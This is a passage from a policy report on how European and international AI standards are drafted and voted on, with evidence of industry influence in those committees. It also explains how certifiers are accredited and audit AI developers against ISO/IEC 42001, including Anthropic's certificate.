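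European organisations for consumers, trade unions, the environment and small businesses have no vote. They can attend meetings as observers, nominate experts to working groups and submit a formal opinion on a draft. CEN received 57 such opinions in 2025, of which 15 were unfavourable. CEN's committees must consider and respond to an unfavourable opinion, but the opinion does not count as a vote against the draft.

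### ETSI and the 2022 Regulation

Companies join the third European standards organisation, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), directly rather than through a national body, as Small Business Standards' *How are standards drafted* explains. However, national bodies vote on formal European standards. Larger companies pay larger contributions and have more votes in ETSI's weighted member ballots. Several companies from the same corporate group can be members.

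Companies can vote directly at ETSI, which brings in technical expertise quickly and suited telecoms, where manufacturers need their equipment to work together. This arrangement is harder to defend when the resulting standard helps determine what counts as compliance with EU law. When the European Commission proposed changing the rules in February 2022, it objected that some multinationals had more votes at ETSI than the bodies representing whole national communities of stakeholders. It also wanted to limit the influence of companies and countries from outside the EEA.

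Under Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, which has applied since July 2023, only national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a Commission request for a standard, whether to start the projects needed to fulfil it, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the standard. Companies can still draft standards and comment on them. The Regulation covers national bodies from the EU and EEA, which is why CEN and CENELEC introduced a separate count of those bodies' votes.

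The separate count does not seem to have changed the outcome of any request so far. CEN reports that, under the new rules, its members have approved every request on both counts. We can't infer much from this about closer votes on the standards themselves.

The Commission left ETSI out when it asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, this was reportedly because the Commission thought US and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, but its account fits the Commission's public criticism of ETSI.

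### One company in several countries

Suppose an American AI developer has subsidiaries in London, Munich, Paris and Dublin. It can join the US mirror committee through INCITS, and may get more than one seat if its divisions are independent enough. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company in Europe can join the national body of each country where it has a branch. The developer can therefore also seek a place on the British, German, French and Irish committees, either directly or through a trade association.

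That makes five mirror committees, each deciding one vote at SC 42. Four also help decide votes at CEN, where their countries have 36% of the total population. The developer controls none of these votes and would have to persuade the other members of each committee separately. It would still hear five national discussions, while a small company or charity would probably hear one.

Each of the five national bodies can also nominate one of the developer's employees to the same SC 42 working group. A limit on experts per country would not prevent this, because each employee would count towards a different country's limit. ANSI's balance rules would not prevent it either, since they apply only to the American committee. Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees say that companies use several national seats this way.

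The developer and its subsidiaries could also join ETSI and vote directly at IEEE. If the developer opened a Chinese subsidiary, Chinese law would entitle that subsidiary to take part in standard-setting on equal terms with domestic firms, but it would still need approval to join the national committee.

Regulation 2022/2480 leaves most of these routes open. It gives the final decision on standards requested by the Commission to national bodies in the EEA, but the developer's subsidiaries in Munich, Paris and Dublin can join those bodies on the same terms as local companies.

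## Industry experts in the drafting committees

Company employees on a working group have no vote, but they help write the text that countries vote on later. This drafting work matters especially at JTC 21, the joint CEN-CENELEC committee on AI, because companies that follow its standards can gain a legal presumption that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act.

### What experts do

A project often starts with an open call for contributions, and any expert in the group can send in text. Once there is a draft, experts comment on it clause by clause, typically identifying a passage, explaining the problem and proposing new wording. An editor works the agreed changes into the next version, while the convenor runs the meetings and judges whether the group agrees.

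A few people do most of the drafting. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote standards.

Whoever supplies the first text has an advantage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, says that companies submit their internal policies as input. A company has less to change if the standard is close to its existing policy.

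Suppose a developer's policy requires tests before every "major" release and lets the developer decide which releases are major. If the first draft of a standard copies this rule, an expert who wants tests before all releases has to notice the word "major", propose a replacement and persuade the group. The developer's expert only has to prevent agreement on a change, and the clause also stays if nobody has time to challenge it.

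In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that requirements cost industry a lot of money, and that lobbying had often limited ISO/IEC standards to recommendations. Only requirements help a company gain the presumption of conformity under the AI Act, so these standards contain too few of them for JTC 21's purposes.

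JTC 21 often started from ISO/IEC texts. In autumn 2024, its chair published an overview in which more than a third of the committee's projects closely resembled ISO/IEC standards. It named editors for seven of those standards, and six of the seven were company employees.

The quality management project shows the influence a first text can have, and its limits. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 at SC 42 and, as of January 2025, was also editing JTC 21's work on the same subject. According to the expert active in both committees, large technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 itself. Others objected that the standard concerns an organisation's processes, whereas the AI Act concerns products. The two sides eventually agreed to go through the standard line by line and diverge where necessary, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

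The ISO/IEC definition of risk caused a similar dispute. The same expert said the definition would have let companies balance people's rights against profit, and that nobody at SC 42 had challenged it until the problem came up at JTC 21. The Commission separately concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet the Act's requirements for quality management, partly because of the standard's concept of risk.

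*Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, reports that JTC 21's own standard on the subject, EN 18286, became the first harmonised standard under the AI Act in October 2026. So the committee did not simply adopt the text that large companies preferred. But unlike SC 42, it had a law to compare the text with and a regulator willing to reject it.

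### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore compiled its own, which it published in January 2025:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |
| Total | 143 | 100% |

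Companies and consultancies together make up 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, most of which had only one person on the list. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four.

The European Commission gave a different account in February 2026. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. A year earlier, its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had acknowledged that industry was still the majority.

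Corporate Europe Observatory found most of its 143 people by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It added people whom others described as members, and a few from sources such as conference profiles. It could not confirm every claim of membership. It also missed many experts. The Commission put the number registered at more than 200. If none of the missing experts worked for companies or consultancies, the industry share would fall below 40%.

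Some kinds of expert may be more likely than others to list their committee membership online, although Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to assume so. A consultant can win business by advertising a seat, while a civil servant has much less reason to mention one.

The Commission reported neither the questionnaire's response rate nor the exact shares. Experts who care about representation were probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. The category of "independents" is also doubtful, because a self-employed consultant with corporate clients could reasonably choose it.

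This category could account for the whole disagreement. In Corporate Europe Observatory's data, academia, civil society and "everyone else" total 65 people, or 45% of the committee. If seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the non-industry share would have exceeded 50%.

Some national committees publish their membership lists, which help in estimating the makeup of JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the AI committees in France, the UK and the Netherlands. Civil society made up 4% of the French committee and held two of the 89 places on the UK committee. These committees nominate many of JTC 21's experts, so it seems likely that companies and their consultants held about half of its seats or somewhat more in early 2025, and that civil society held around a tenth.

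Neither count measures influence. The civil society organisations at JTC 21's plenary in November 2025, which had around 200 registered participants, included consumer, trade union and small-business bodies and several non-profits, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). But an expert who attends twice a year and one who edits a draft full-time each count as one person.

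Even less information is available about SC 42. People who work in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that JTC 21 is more diverse than SC 42, and that large technology companies are almost the only participants at the international level. SC 42's convenors at the time included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia.

### What interviews add, and which developers are missing

Because so little is public, Roberts and Ziosi had to interview insiders. They chose 50 interviewees to cover as wide a range of views as possible, including people who write standards at ISO or IEC, people at rival bodies such as industry consortia, and people in government and business who use the results. They included the last two groups because standards-makers have an interest in their own institution's work. One interviewee complained that some of them treat every problem as a nail for ISO to hammer.

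The interviews used bias in large language models as a case study. Interviewees said the international bodies represent a broad range of countries, but they still named participation as one of the main challenges. A sample like this is useful for finding out what kinds of problems exist, but not how common they are or what share of experts work for industry.

Interviewees told Corporate Europe Observatory about the practical obstacles. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. One person from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to documents, while some colleagues had twenty years' experience of the procedures. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, agreed that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits, even when the non-profits mobilise everything they can.

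The industry experts mostly come from established technology companies. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Google, Huawei, Intel, Oracle and Qualcomm all had people on JTC 21. It mentions nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, and neither company was on the US mirror committee's 2024 list. Both may have joined since, but outsiders cannot easily check without a public membership list.

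Frontier model developers have had other venues for this work. The Commission asked JTC 21 for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education or the workplace, while the AI Act deals with general-purpose models through a separate code of practice. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs who led the drafting of that code. OpenAI and Anthropic also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes technical reports. Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic as an early user of ISO/IEC 42001, so a frontier developer may well adopt a standard that other companies wrote.

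The drafting committees may have too little of the expertise needed to write standards for the most advanced AI models. This is at least as plausible as the usual account of industry influence, in which the companies with those models dominate the committees.

### Why committees need industry

Companies that build AI systems know which properties they can measure, what a test costs and how systems fail in use. Developers of frontier models also hold much of the evidence about them, including training data, internal test results and incident records. Without these companies' engineers, a committee would write requirements for systems that its members knew mostly as outsiders.

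Industry experts' practical knowledge is more valuable because the standards must be precise. The European Commission intends to assess JTC 21's standards against a checklist, under which requirements must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests must be reproducible and appropriate. Someone who has run such tests on a real product is more likely to write a usable one than a lawyer who may know exactly what the AI Act means by accuracy but not how to measure it.

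Companies are also the main users of standards. If a standard demands something impractical, they can try to show compliance another way, which leaves the regulator to assess a different argument for each product. Engineers from industry can point out impractical requirements before the standard is published.

Companies also want different things from a standard. A medical device maker that buys an AI model may want much more documentation than its supplier wants to provide. Small companies often prefer simple, specific rules because they can't afford a compliance department to interpret vague ones. These conflicts provide some protection against any one company's preferences dominating the standard.

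Industry experts help write the drafts, but others make the final decisions. National bodies vote on a draft after a public enquiry, and the Commission decides whether the result supports the law. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts and found problems with their structure, scope and level of detail. EU governments and the European Parliament can also formally object to a harmonised standard.

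These arguments seem strong enough to show that committees should include industry, but they do not show that companies should hold a majority or that the experts' employers should be kept secret from the public.

### Capture and undisclosed clients

The worry about capture is that companies use their knowledge of the technology to get rules that suit them. Hallensleben said that global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. A company that must comply with a standard has an obvious reason to want this, and its engineers may sincerely believe it is also the better engineering choice.

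Working groups are vulnerable because someone has to judge whether they have reached consensus. One experienced expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands to support much the same view, but turned out to "have the same line manager". A convenor who hears experts from seven countries agree may reasonably conclude that support is broad. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's report, speakers at JTC 21 meetings are introduced only by name and country.

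Companies can also influence the meetings where countries vote. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21. They had to present the national position, but an anonymous expert said a delegate could "abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object". Microsoft also provided the venue for a plenary in Dublin in February 2024. The Commission replied that the host country's standards body chooses the venue, and that a university hosted the next meeting.

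Consultants are harder to assess than company employees. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people on JTC 21, and consultants do not have to declare publicly who is paying for their work. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. The US rules described earlier at least require members to disclose whom they represent.

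The evidence for this last practice is thin, since it comes from unnamed sources and Corporate Europe Observatory does not identify a particular client or contract. A consultant could also sit on a committee without representing a client, to learn the standard early and sell advice on it. The lack of disclosure makes it very difficult to tell these cases apart and to judge how large the problem is.

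Confidentiality rules add to the difficulty. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants who use information from a meeting must not reveal other participants' identities or employers, unless these are in the official minutes or they have consent. Such rules can help people speak frankly and change their minds, but they also prevent an expert who notices a pattern, such as the seven raised hands, from describing it publicly with names.

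### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so the complaint was about how the Commission supervises them. The group wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, give access to minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

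The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked 13 questions and requested documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with court rulings that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

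The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted that it had to monitor the work and said that seven of its officials were registered as observers at JTC 21. But it held no documents showing who the experts worked for, though officials who attend the meetings presumably know many of the experts. The committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each person.

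The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. Drafts and minutes have no such effect, it said, so the public's right to see the law does not extend to them, and releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Commission also rejected rules like those for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

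This is a good objection to banning conflicts of interest but a weak one to disclosing them, because a public register of employers and clients would not exclude anybody. The Commission said that it would first have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model, which depends partly on selling standards. A list of affiliations seems unlikely to reduce those sales. The Commission had earlier also cited data protection, but several national bodies already publish who sits on their AI committees.

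Anjinho was not satisfied with the Commission's reply on transparency either. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court of Justice had ruled only on finished standards, not on whether the public interest could also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

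On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to ensure more transparency from the organisations that develop the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply. By then the Official Journal had cited EN 18286. By the Commission's own reasoning, it must disclose the text of that standard on request, but the people who request it still have no right to know who wrote it.

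### Funded seats, a task group and zero drafts

The EU already funds some organisations to take part in standard-setting. The European Commission reports average annual grants of €1.65 million to Small Business Standards, €1.37 million to the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC. These amounts cover all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC described collecting feedback and taking part in meetings as a full-time job.

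The money seems to have bought real participation. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. Small Business Standards convenes the group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which probably gives it more influence than several ordinary seats would. ECOS, however, mostly just follows the AI work. All four organisations still lack a vote, and following SC 42 as well as JTC 21 roughly doubles the work.

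ETUC and Small Business Standards also initiated the inclusiveness task group, which JTC 21 set up in January 2023. The group meets monthly. It produced the questionnaire and helps publish a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The newsletter can include only limited information about unfinished standards, and ETUC refers readers who want details to their national standards body. After the questionnaire, the task group proposed several measures to make the process more inclusive, but these are on the same restricted platform as the results. The group can recruit and inform people but has no power over whom the national bodies appoint.

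Pressure to finish the standards has worked against wider participation. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to give six of its most delayed drafts to a small group of "already-active experts", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The request was an understandable response to missed deadlines, but active experts tend to be those whose employers can spare them. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that leaders of several of the projects asked for the consensus process to be restored.

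A year later, the Commission proposed new rules that would strengthen standards bodies' duty to include small companies, civil society, academia and public authorities, and add transparency requirements. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* notes that the proposal also aims to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four. The proposal could help with disclosure, but the Parliament and the Council must first agree to it. Shorter deadlines may make it harder for organisations with one or two experts to keep up.

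In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a pilot to broaden who contributes to the first drafts of AI standards. NIST gathers suggestions from anyone interested, writes a preliminary version called a "zero draft" and offers it to a standards organisation as a starting point. The topics include testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets. A charity that can't afford years of committee meetings can still send NIST a few pages of comments.

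Zero drafts address the advantage of writing the first text more directly than the other remedies do. They would probably help most on subjects where only one or two companies have a policy ready to submit. But large companies can comment on a zero draft too, and the committee can rewrite it afterwards, when the charity may no longer be following the work. Other countries may also be wary of starting from a text that a US government agency wrote.

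## How a certification body is authorised and audits an AI developer

Certification bodies are mostly private firms. In most countries, such a firm can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without permission, so a buyer who wants to rely on a certificate needs to know who has checked the certifier.

### The accreditation chain

National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, ANAB in the United States and RvA in the Netherlands, do this checking. Two international associations used to give these bodies grounds to trust each other's work. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered certification, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered laboratories. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over from both on 1 January 2026, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International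 Accreditation Organisations* (2026).

ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* describes Global ACI's job as managing recognition arrangements. Global ACI does not accredit certifiers itself. Under the arrangements, accreditation bodies evaluate one another, and those that pass treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* gives the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

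Each link in the chain has its own standard:

| Organisation | What it does | Standard it must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation body | Assesses certification bodies and laboratories | ISO/IEC 17011 |
| Certification body for management systems | Audits how organisations run their processes | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus ISO/IEC 42006 for AI |
| Certification body for products | Certifies products, processes and services | ISO/IEC 17065 |
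| Laboratory | Tests products and samples | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| AI developer seeking a certificate | Manages its own AI work | ISO/IEC 42001 |

A firm accredited under ISO/IEC 17021-1 has shown that it can audit an organisation, and a laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 has shown that it can test a model, but neither accreditation covers the other task.

The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is a long checklist that NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, uses for part of an accreditation assessment. The certifier writes next to each clause which of its procedures meets it, and NABCB's assessors mark whether they agree. Accreditation assessors also sit in on some of the certifier's audits, a practice the industry calls witnessing.

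A certification body may need more than one accreditation in practice. In November 2025, BSI (2025) announced that UKAS and RvA had accredited it to certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. About four months later, BSI (2026) announced a third accreditation, from ANAB. BSI would have had little reason to seek three if every customer accepted any one of them.

*Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that Canada's accreditor, the Standards Council of Canada, accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, MHM Advisory, while the AI-specific rules in ISO/IEC 42006 were still a draft. Jose Costa of MHM warned about cheap certificates from unaccredited firms, because nobody independent has checked those firms' competence or impartiality. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his point seems correct.

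### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of a developer

ISO/IEC 42001 covers organisations that develop, provide or use AI, so a frontier developer and a bank that buys a chatbot can both hold a certificate. The organisation must set up a management system, meaning a connected set of policies, objectives and processes for its AI work. The main parts are:

- **Scope.** The organisation decides which activities, sites and AI systems the management system covers.
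- **Risk assessment.** It identifies what could go wrong, judges how serious each risk is and decides what to do about it.
- **Impact assessment.** It considers what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and society, as well as to its own business.
- **Controls.** It chooses measures to deal with the risks and compares them with a reference list in the standard's Annex A, to see whether it has overlooked anything.
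- **Statement of applicability.** It lists the controls it has chosen and justifies including or leaving out those in Annex A.
- **Internal audit and management review.** It checks its own system at planned intervals, and senior managers consider the results.

Suppose a developer finds that its model sometimes gives dangerous chemistry advice. To conform to the standard, the developer would record the risk, assess who could get hurt, choose a control such as a filter, make someone responsible for that control and later check whether it works. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the standard does not specify how often the filter may fail.

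One lesson of the Canadian pilot, according to Sartoretto, was that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general". A more specific standard would be easier to audit strictly but could not apply to both the developer and the bank.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of the certifier

ISO/IEC 42006, another SC 42 document, sets the extra rules for certifiers. Published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), it supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for auditing management systems.

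Each auditor needs university-level education or equivalent training and at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection. They also need at least one year of work related to AI systems, 24 hours of audit training, and recent experience of at least ten audit days or three full management-system audits. A team leader normally needs to have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had done so when the standard came out, so three information security audits can count instead until the end of 2027.

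One year of work related to AI is little experience for someone who audits a frontier developer. The rules partly compensate by also setting requirements for the audit team as a whole. Together, the auditors must know all the controls in Annex A, understand machine learning, and cover the technical fields in the client's scope, such as natural language processing. They must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the management system. The certifier can bring in technical experts, who work under an auditor's direction. However, the competence requirements do not mention tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

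Other rules protect the certifier's independence. It may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". Auditors may point out opportunities for improvement but not recommend specific solutions. These rules limit what else the certifier can sell to the developer, but the developer still pays for the audit.

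The certifier also needs insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. This could rule out smaller certifiers for a frontier developer with very large revenue.

Access to confidential material matters a lot in audits of frontier AI developers. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything relevant, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier concludes that it cannot audit adequately without the material, the audit cannot go ahead until they agree on access. This gives the certifier some leverage, but it may well decide that it can check whether staff follow a procedure without seeing training data.

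The rules on remote audits are fairly permissive. The certifier must first analyse the risks, considering factors such as its own and the client's infrastructure, the client's sector and how well earlier remote audits went. It must document its reasons, identify the remote activities in the audit plan and report, and avoid remote methods if they pose unacceptable risks to the audit's effectiveness. This flexibility seems sensible for companies whose staff and systems are mostly online.

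Europe may adopt the same rules. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026) lists a public enquiry on the text under JTC 21, from 11 August to 10 October 2026. However, the Commission has found that ISO/IEC 42001 itself does not meet the AI Act's quality management requirements.

### Working out the audit time

ISO/IEC 42006 does not let the certifier choose the length of an audit freely. The calculation starts from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle and the client's role. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, from a commercial audit firm, gives the baseline in auditor days. These are some of its rows:

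| People in scope | AI producer | AI developer or provider | AI user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 17.5 |

According to Sensiba, a producer is responsible for the full life cycle of a product or service that uses AI, from design to deployment. Contractors count towards the headcount, and part-time work counts as a fraction of a full-time post.

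Suppose a developer has 80 people who work on AI full-time and 40 who spend half their time on it. Its headcount is 80 + (40 × 0.5) = 100. If it has several roles, the baseline is 16 auditor days.

The certifier then adjusts the baseline. NSAI, an Irish certification body, considers the complexity of the AI systems, the sensitivity of their uses and the client's external dependencies when it plans an audit. If the certifier added 25%, for example, the audit would increase from 16 to 20 auditor days, or two working weeks for two auditors.

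The two auditors would have to work separately for most of that time. According to European Accreditation's *Question 50.3 ISO/IEC 17021-1 cl. 9.1.4* (2025), two people who spend a day auditing the same staff together normally count as one auditor day. The total includes time for writing the report and for team discussion, but if the certifier finds problems, it must schedule extra time to evaluate the client's corrections.

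Baseline audit time grows much more slowly than headcount. The baseline for a company with 175 people in scope is only about 2.7 times as long as for one with ten. Sensiba's table stops at 175, and a large frontier developer could easily have more people than that in scope. If a developer trains a far more capable model with the same headcount, the baseline stays the same, and only the adjustments could account for the difference.

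### From application to certificate

The developer first proposes a scope and tells the certifier about its sites, outsourced work and any consultants who helped build the management system. The certifier checks whether it is competent to do the audit, and it can decline the application. Under ISO/IEC 42006, it must also make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. It then names the auditors, and the developer may object to an auditor for a valid reason.

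In **Stage 1**, the auditors mostly assess the design of the developer's AI management system and whether the developer is ready for a full audit. They read the AI policy, risk assessment and other required documents. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* says the firm's auditors also discuss the business context with top management and review the choice of controls. The auditors report their results in writing, including any weaknesses that could cause problems later, and the developer normally gets time to fix these before the next stage.

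In **stage 2** the auditors examine whether the system works in practice and whether the developer follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They interview staff, observe work and read records. They take samples, because nobody could check every decision in a large company, and they must make this clear in both the closing meeting and the report.

If the auditors find that the developer has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity and the evidence for it. Suppose the developer's policy requires an impact assessment before every release. If the auditors check five releases and find one without an assessment, they would probably record a minor nonconformity. If none of the five had one, the nonconformity would probably be major, because it would cast doubt on whether the management system works at all.

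The auditors may not suggest the cause of a nonconformity or its solution. The developer must analyse the cause and propose a correction. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept the developer's plan before issuing a certificate. For a major one, it must verify that the correction has been made. If it cannot verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

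People who did not take part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability used in the audit, and state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. A developer can therefore say that its management system is certified, but may not put a certification mark on a model or imply that the certifier approved the model.

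NABCB's text of ISO/IEC 17021-1 includes a note that a management system audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The auditors examine whether the management system enables the developer to meet its legal obligations, but they do not establish that the developer has met them.

### Surveillance and renewal

The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier does a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, the first within 12 months of the certification decision, and a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* puts a surveillance audit at a third of the initial audit time, which is about 6.7 auditor days for the 100-person developer above. The initial audit and two surveillance audits would together take just over 33 auditor days.

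A surveillance audit does not have to cover the whole management system, but it must include the developer's internal audits and management reviews, its response to earlier nonconformities, complaints, and any changes since the last visit. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier must also adapt its surveillance programme to issues with the developer's AI systems and justify the programme.

Between visits, the developer must tell the certifier about changes that may affect whether its management system still meets the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include a new owner, new senior managers, a different scope and major changes to processes, but not a new model. A developer that trains and releases a new model using the same procedures may have no duty to tell the certifier, and could release several models before the auditors return.

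The certifier can carry out audits at short notice or unannounced, for example to investigate a complaint. It must suspend the certificate if the system persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or if the developer refuses scheduled audits. Suspension would rarely last more than six months. If the developer doesn't resolve the problem by the certifier's deadline, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

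Outsiders see very little of this process. The audit report goes to the developer, and the certifier must treat almost everything it learns as confidential. Even when someone makes a valid complaint, the certifier, the developer and the complainant decide together how much of it to make public.

### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and described itself as one of the first frontier AI developers to get one. Schellman, which ANAB had accredited, issued the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 was published six months later, so its rules on auditor competence and audit time were not yet final when Schellman did the audit.

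According to the announcement, the certificate independently validates a framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. Anthropic names four elements:

- policies and processes for designing, developing and deploying AI systems;
- testing and monitoring, to verify that systems behave as intended;
- transparency measures for users and others;
- defined roles, responsibilities and oversight.

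For the element on testing, an auditor can confirm that Anthropic has a testing process, that qualified people run it and that they act on the results. Neither ISO/IEC 17021-1 nor ISO/IEC 42006 requires the auditor to test a model, so the certificate does not mean that Schellman measured how Anthropic's models behave.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities. A model's skill at cyberattacks or at designing biological weapons, however great, would not by itself cause its developer to lose its certificate. In principle, a company could train a highly dangerous model, assess the risk by its own procedures, decide that its safeguards were adequate and remain certified.

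The requirement that developers follow their own policies could partly fill this gap. The announcement also mentions Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company intends to use as its models become more capable. If that policy is part of the certified management system, an auditor could record a nonconformity when the company breaks it. This would be a useful check, but Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it, and the auditor would then audit against the new version.

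A reader who wants to know whether a developer's certificate covers models used only internally has to check the certificate's scope statement, and may have to ask the developer what the wording means. Salesforce says that its certification covers Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI. Anthropic's announcement does not name any models or sites, although the company makes the certificate available on its website. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) does not state the scope either.

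### Uptake and effects

More certifiers now offer accredited ISO/IEC 42001 audits than when Anthropic got its certificate, but the number of companies that have bought one is unclear. In March 2026, BSI described demand for accredited AI audits as growing rapidly, though its assessment is not independent because it sells them. In Canada, Sartoretto reported more certifiers in the pipeline but gave no figure for certified companies. These signs are compatible with Roberts and Ziosi's finding that adoption was generally low, since growth from a small base can be fast.

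There is even less public evidence on whether certification changes what developers do. The most concrete account comes from the Canadian pilot, which began before ISO/IEC 42001 was finalised. The pilot assessed an organisation's management system against the draft and, separately, reviewed AI products and services. It showed that companies needed inventories of their AI systems, records of where their data came from, and better control over models they bought from others. Sartoretto writes that organisations have since been drawing up inventories and clarifying who is responsible for what.

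These benefits are plausible, because a company that does not know which AI systems it runs cannot manage their risks. But the account comes from the accreditation body that ran the pilot, and it does not compare certified companies with similar uncertified ones. Companies that seek a certificate early may also have had good procedures already. A better study would compare incidents, or the results of independent model tests, before and after certification. The confidentiality rules make this difficult without the developers' cooperation.

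The Standards Council of Canada concluded from its pilot that, in higher-risk uses, certifiers should combine ISO/IEC 42001 with a scheme for the sector or application. Such a scheme would add testable criteria and rules for sampling, as schemes for food safety and forestry products already do. ISO/IEC 42006 similarly allows a certifier working under ISO/IEC 17065 to take a company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account when certifying a product, which avoids repeating the same checks. Certifying a frontier model this way would first require agreement on the product tests and what result counts as a pass.

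## How certification bodies influence the standards they audit against

Certification bodies would sell those product tests. They already help write the documents the tests are based on, working through national committees, trade associations, ISO's committee on conformity assessment and their own schemes.

### Committee seats and trade associations

A certifier can join a mirror committee like any other company, and its employees can then comment on drafts and help decide the country's vote. It is hard to tell how many certifiers do this. BSI (2023) sorts the 118 experts then on the UK's AI committee into nine groups, including large enterprises, consultancies and academics, but has no group for certifiers. In the United States, a certifier might count as "general interest" under ANSI's three minimum categories, alongside charities, although it would earn money from the standard.

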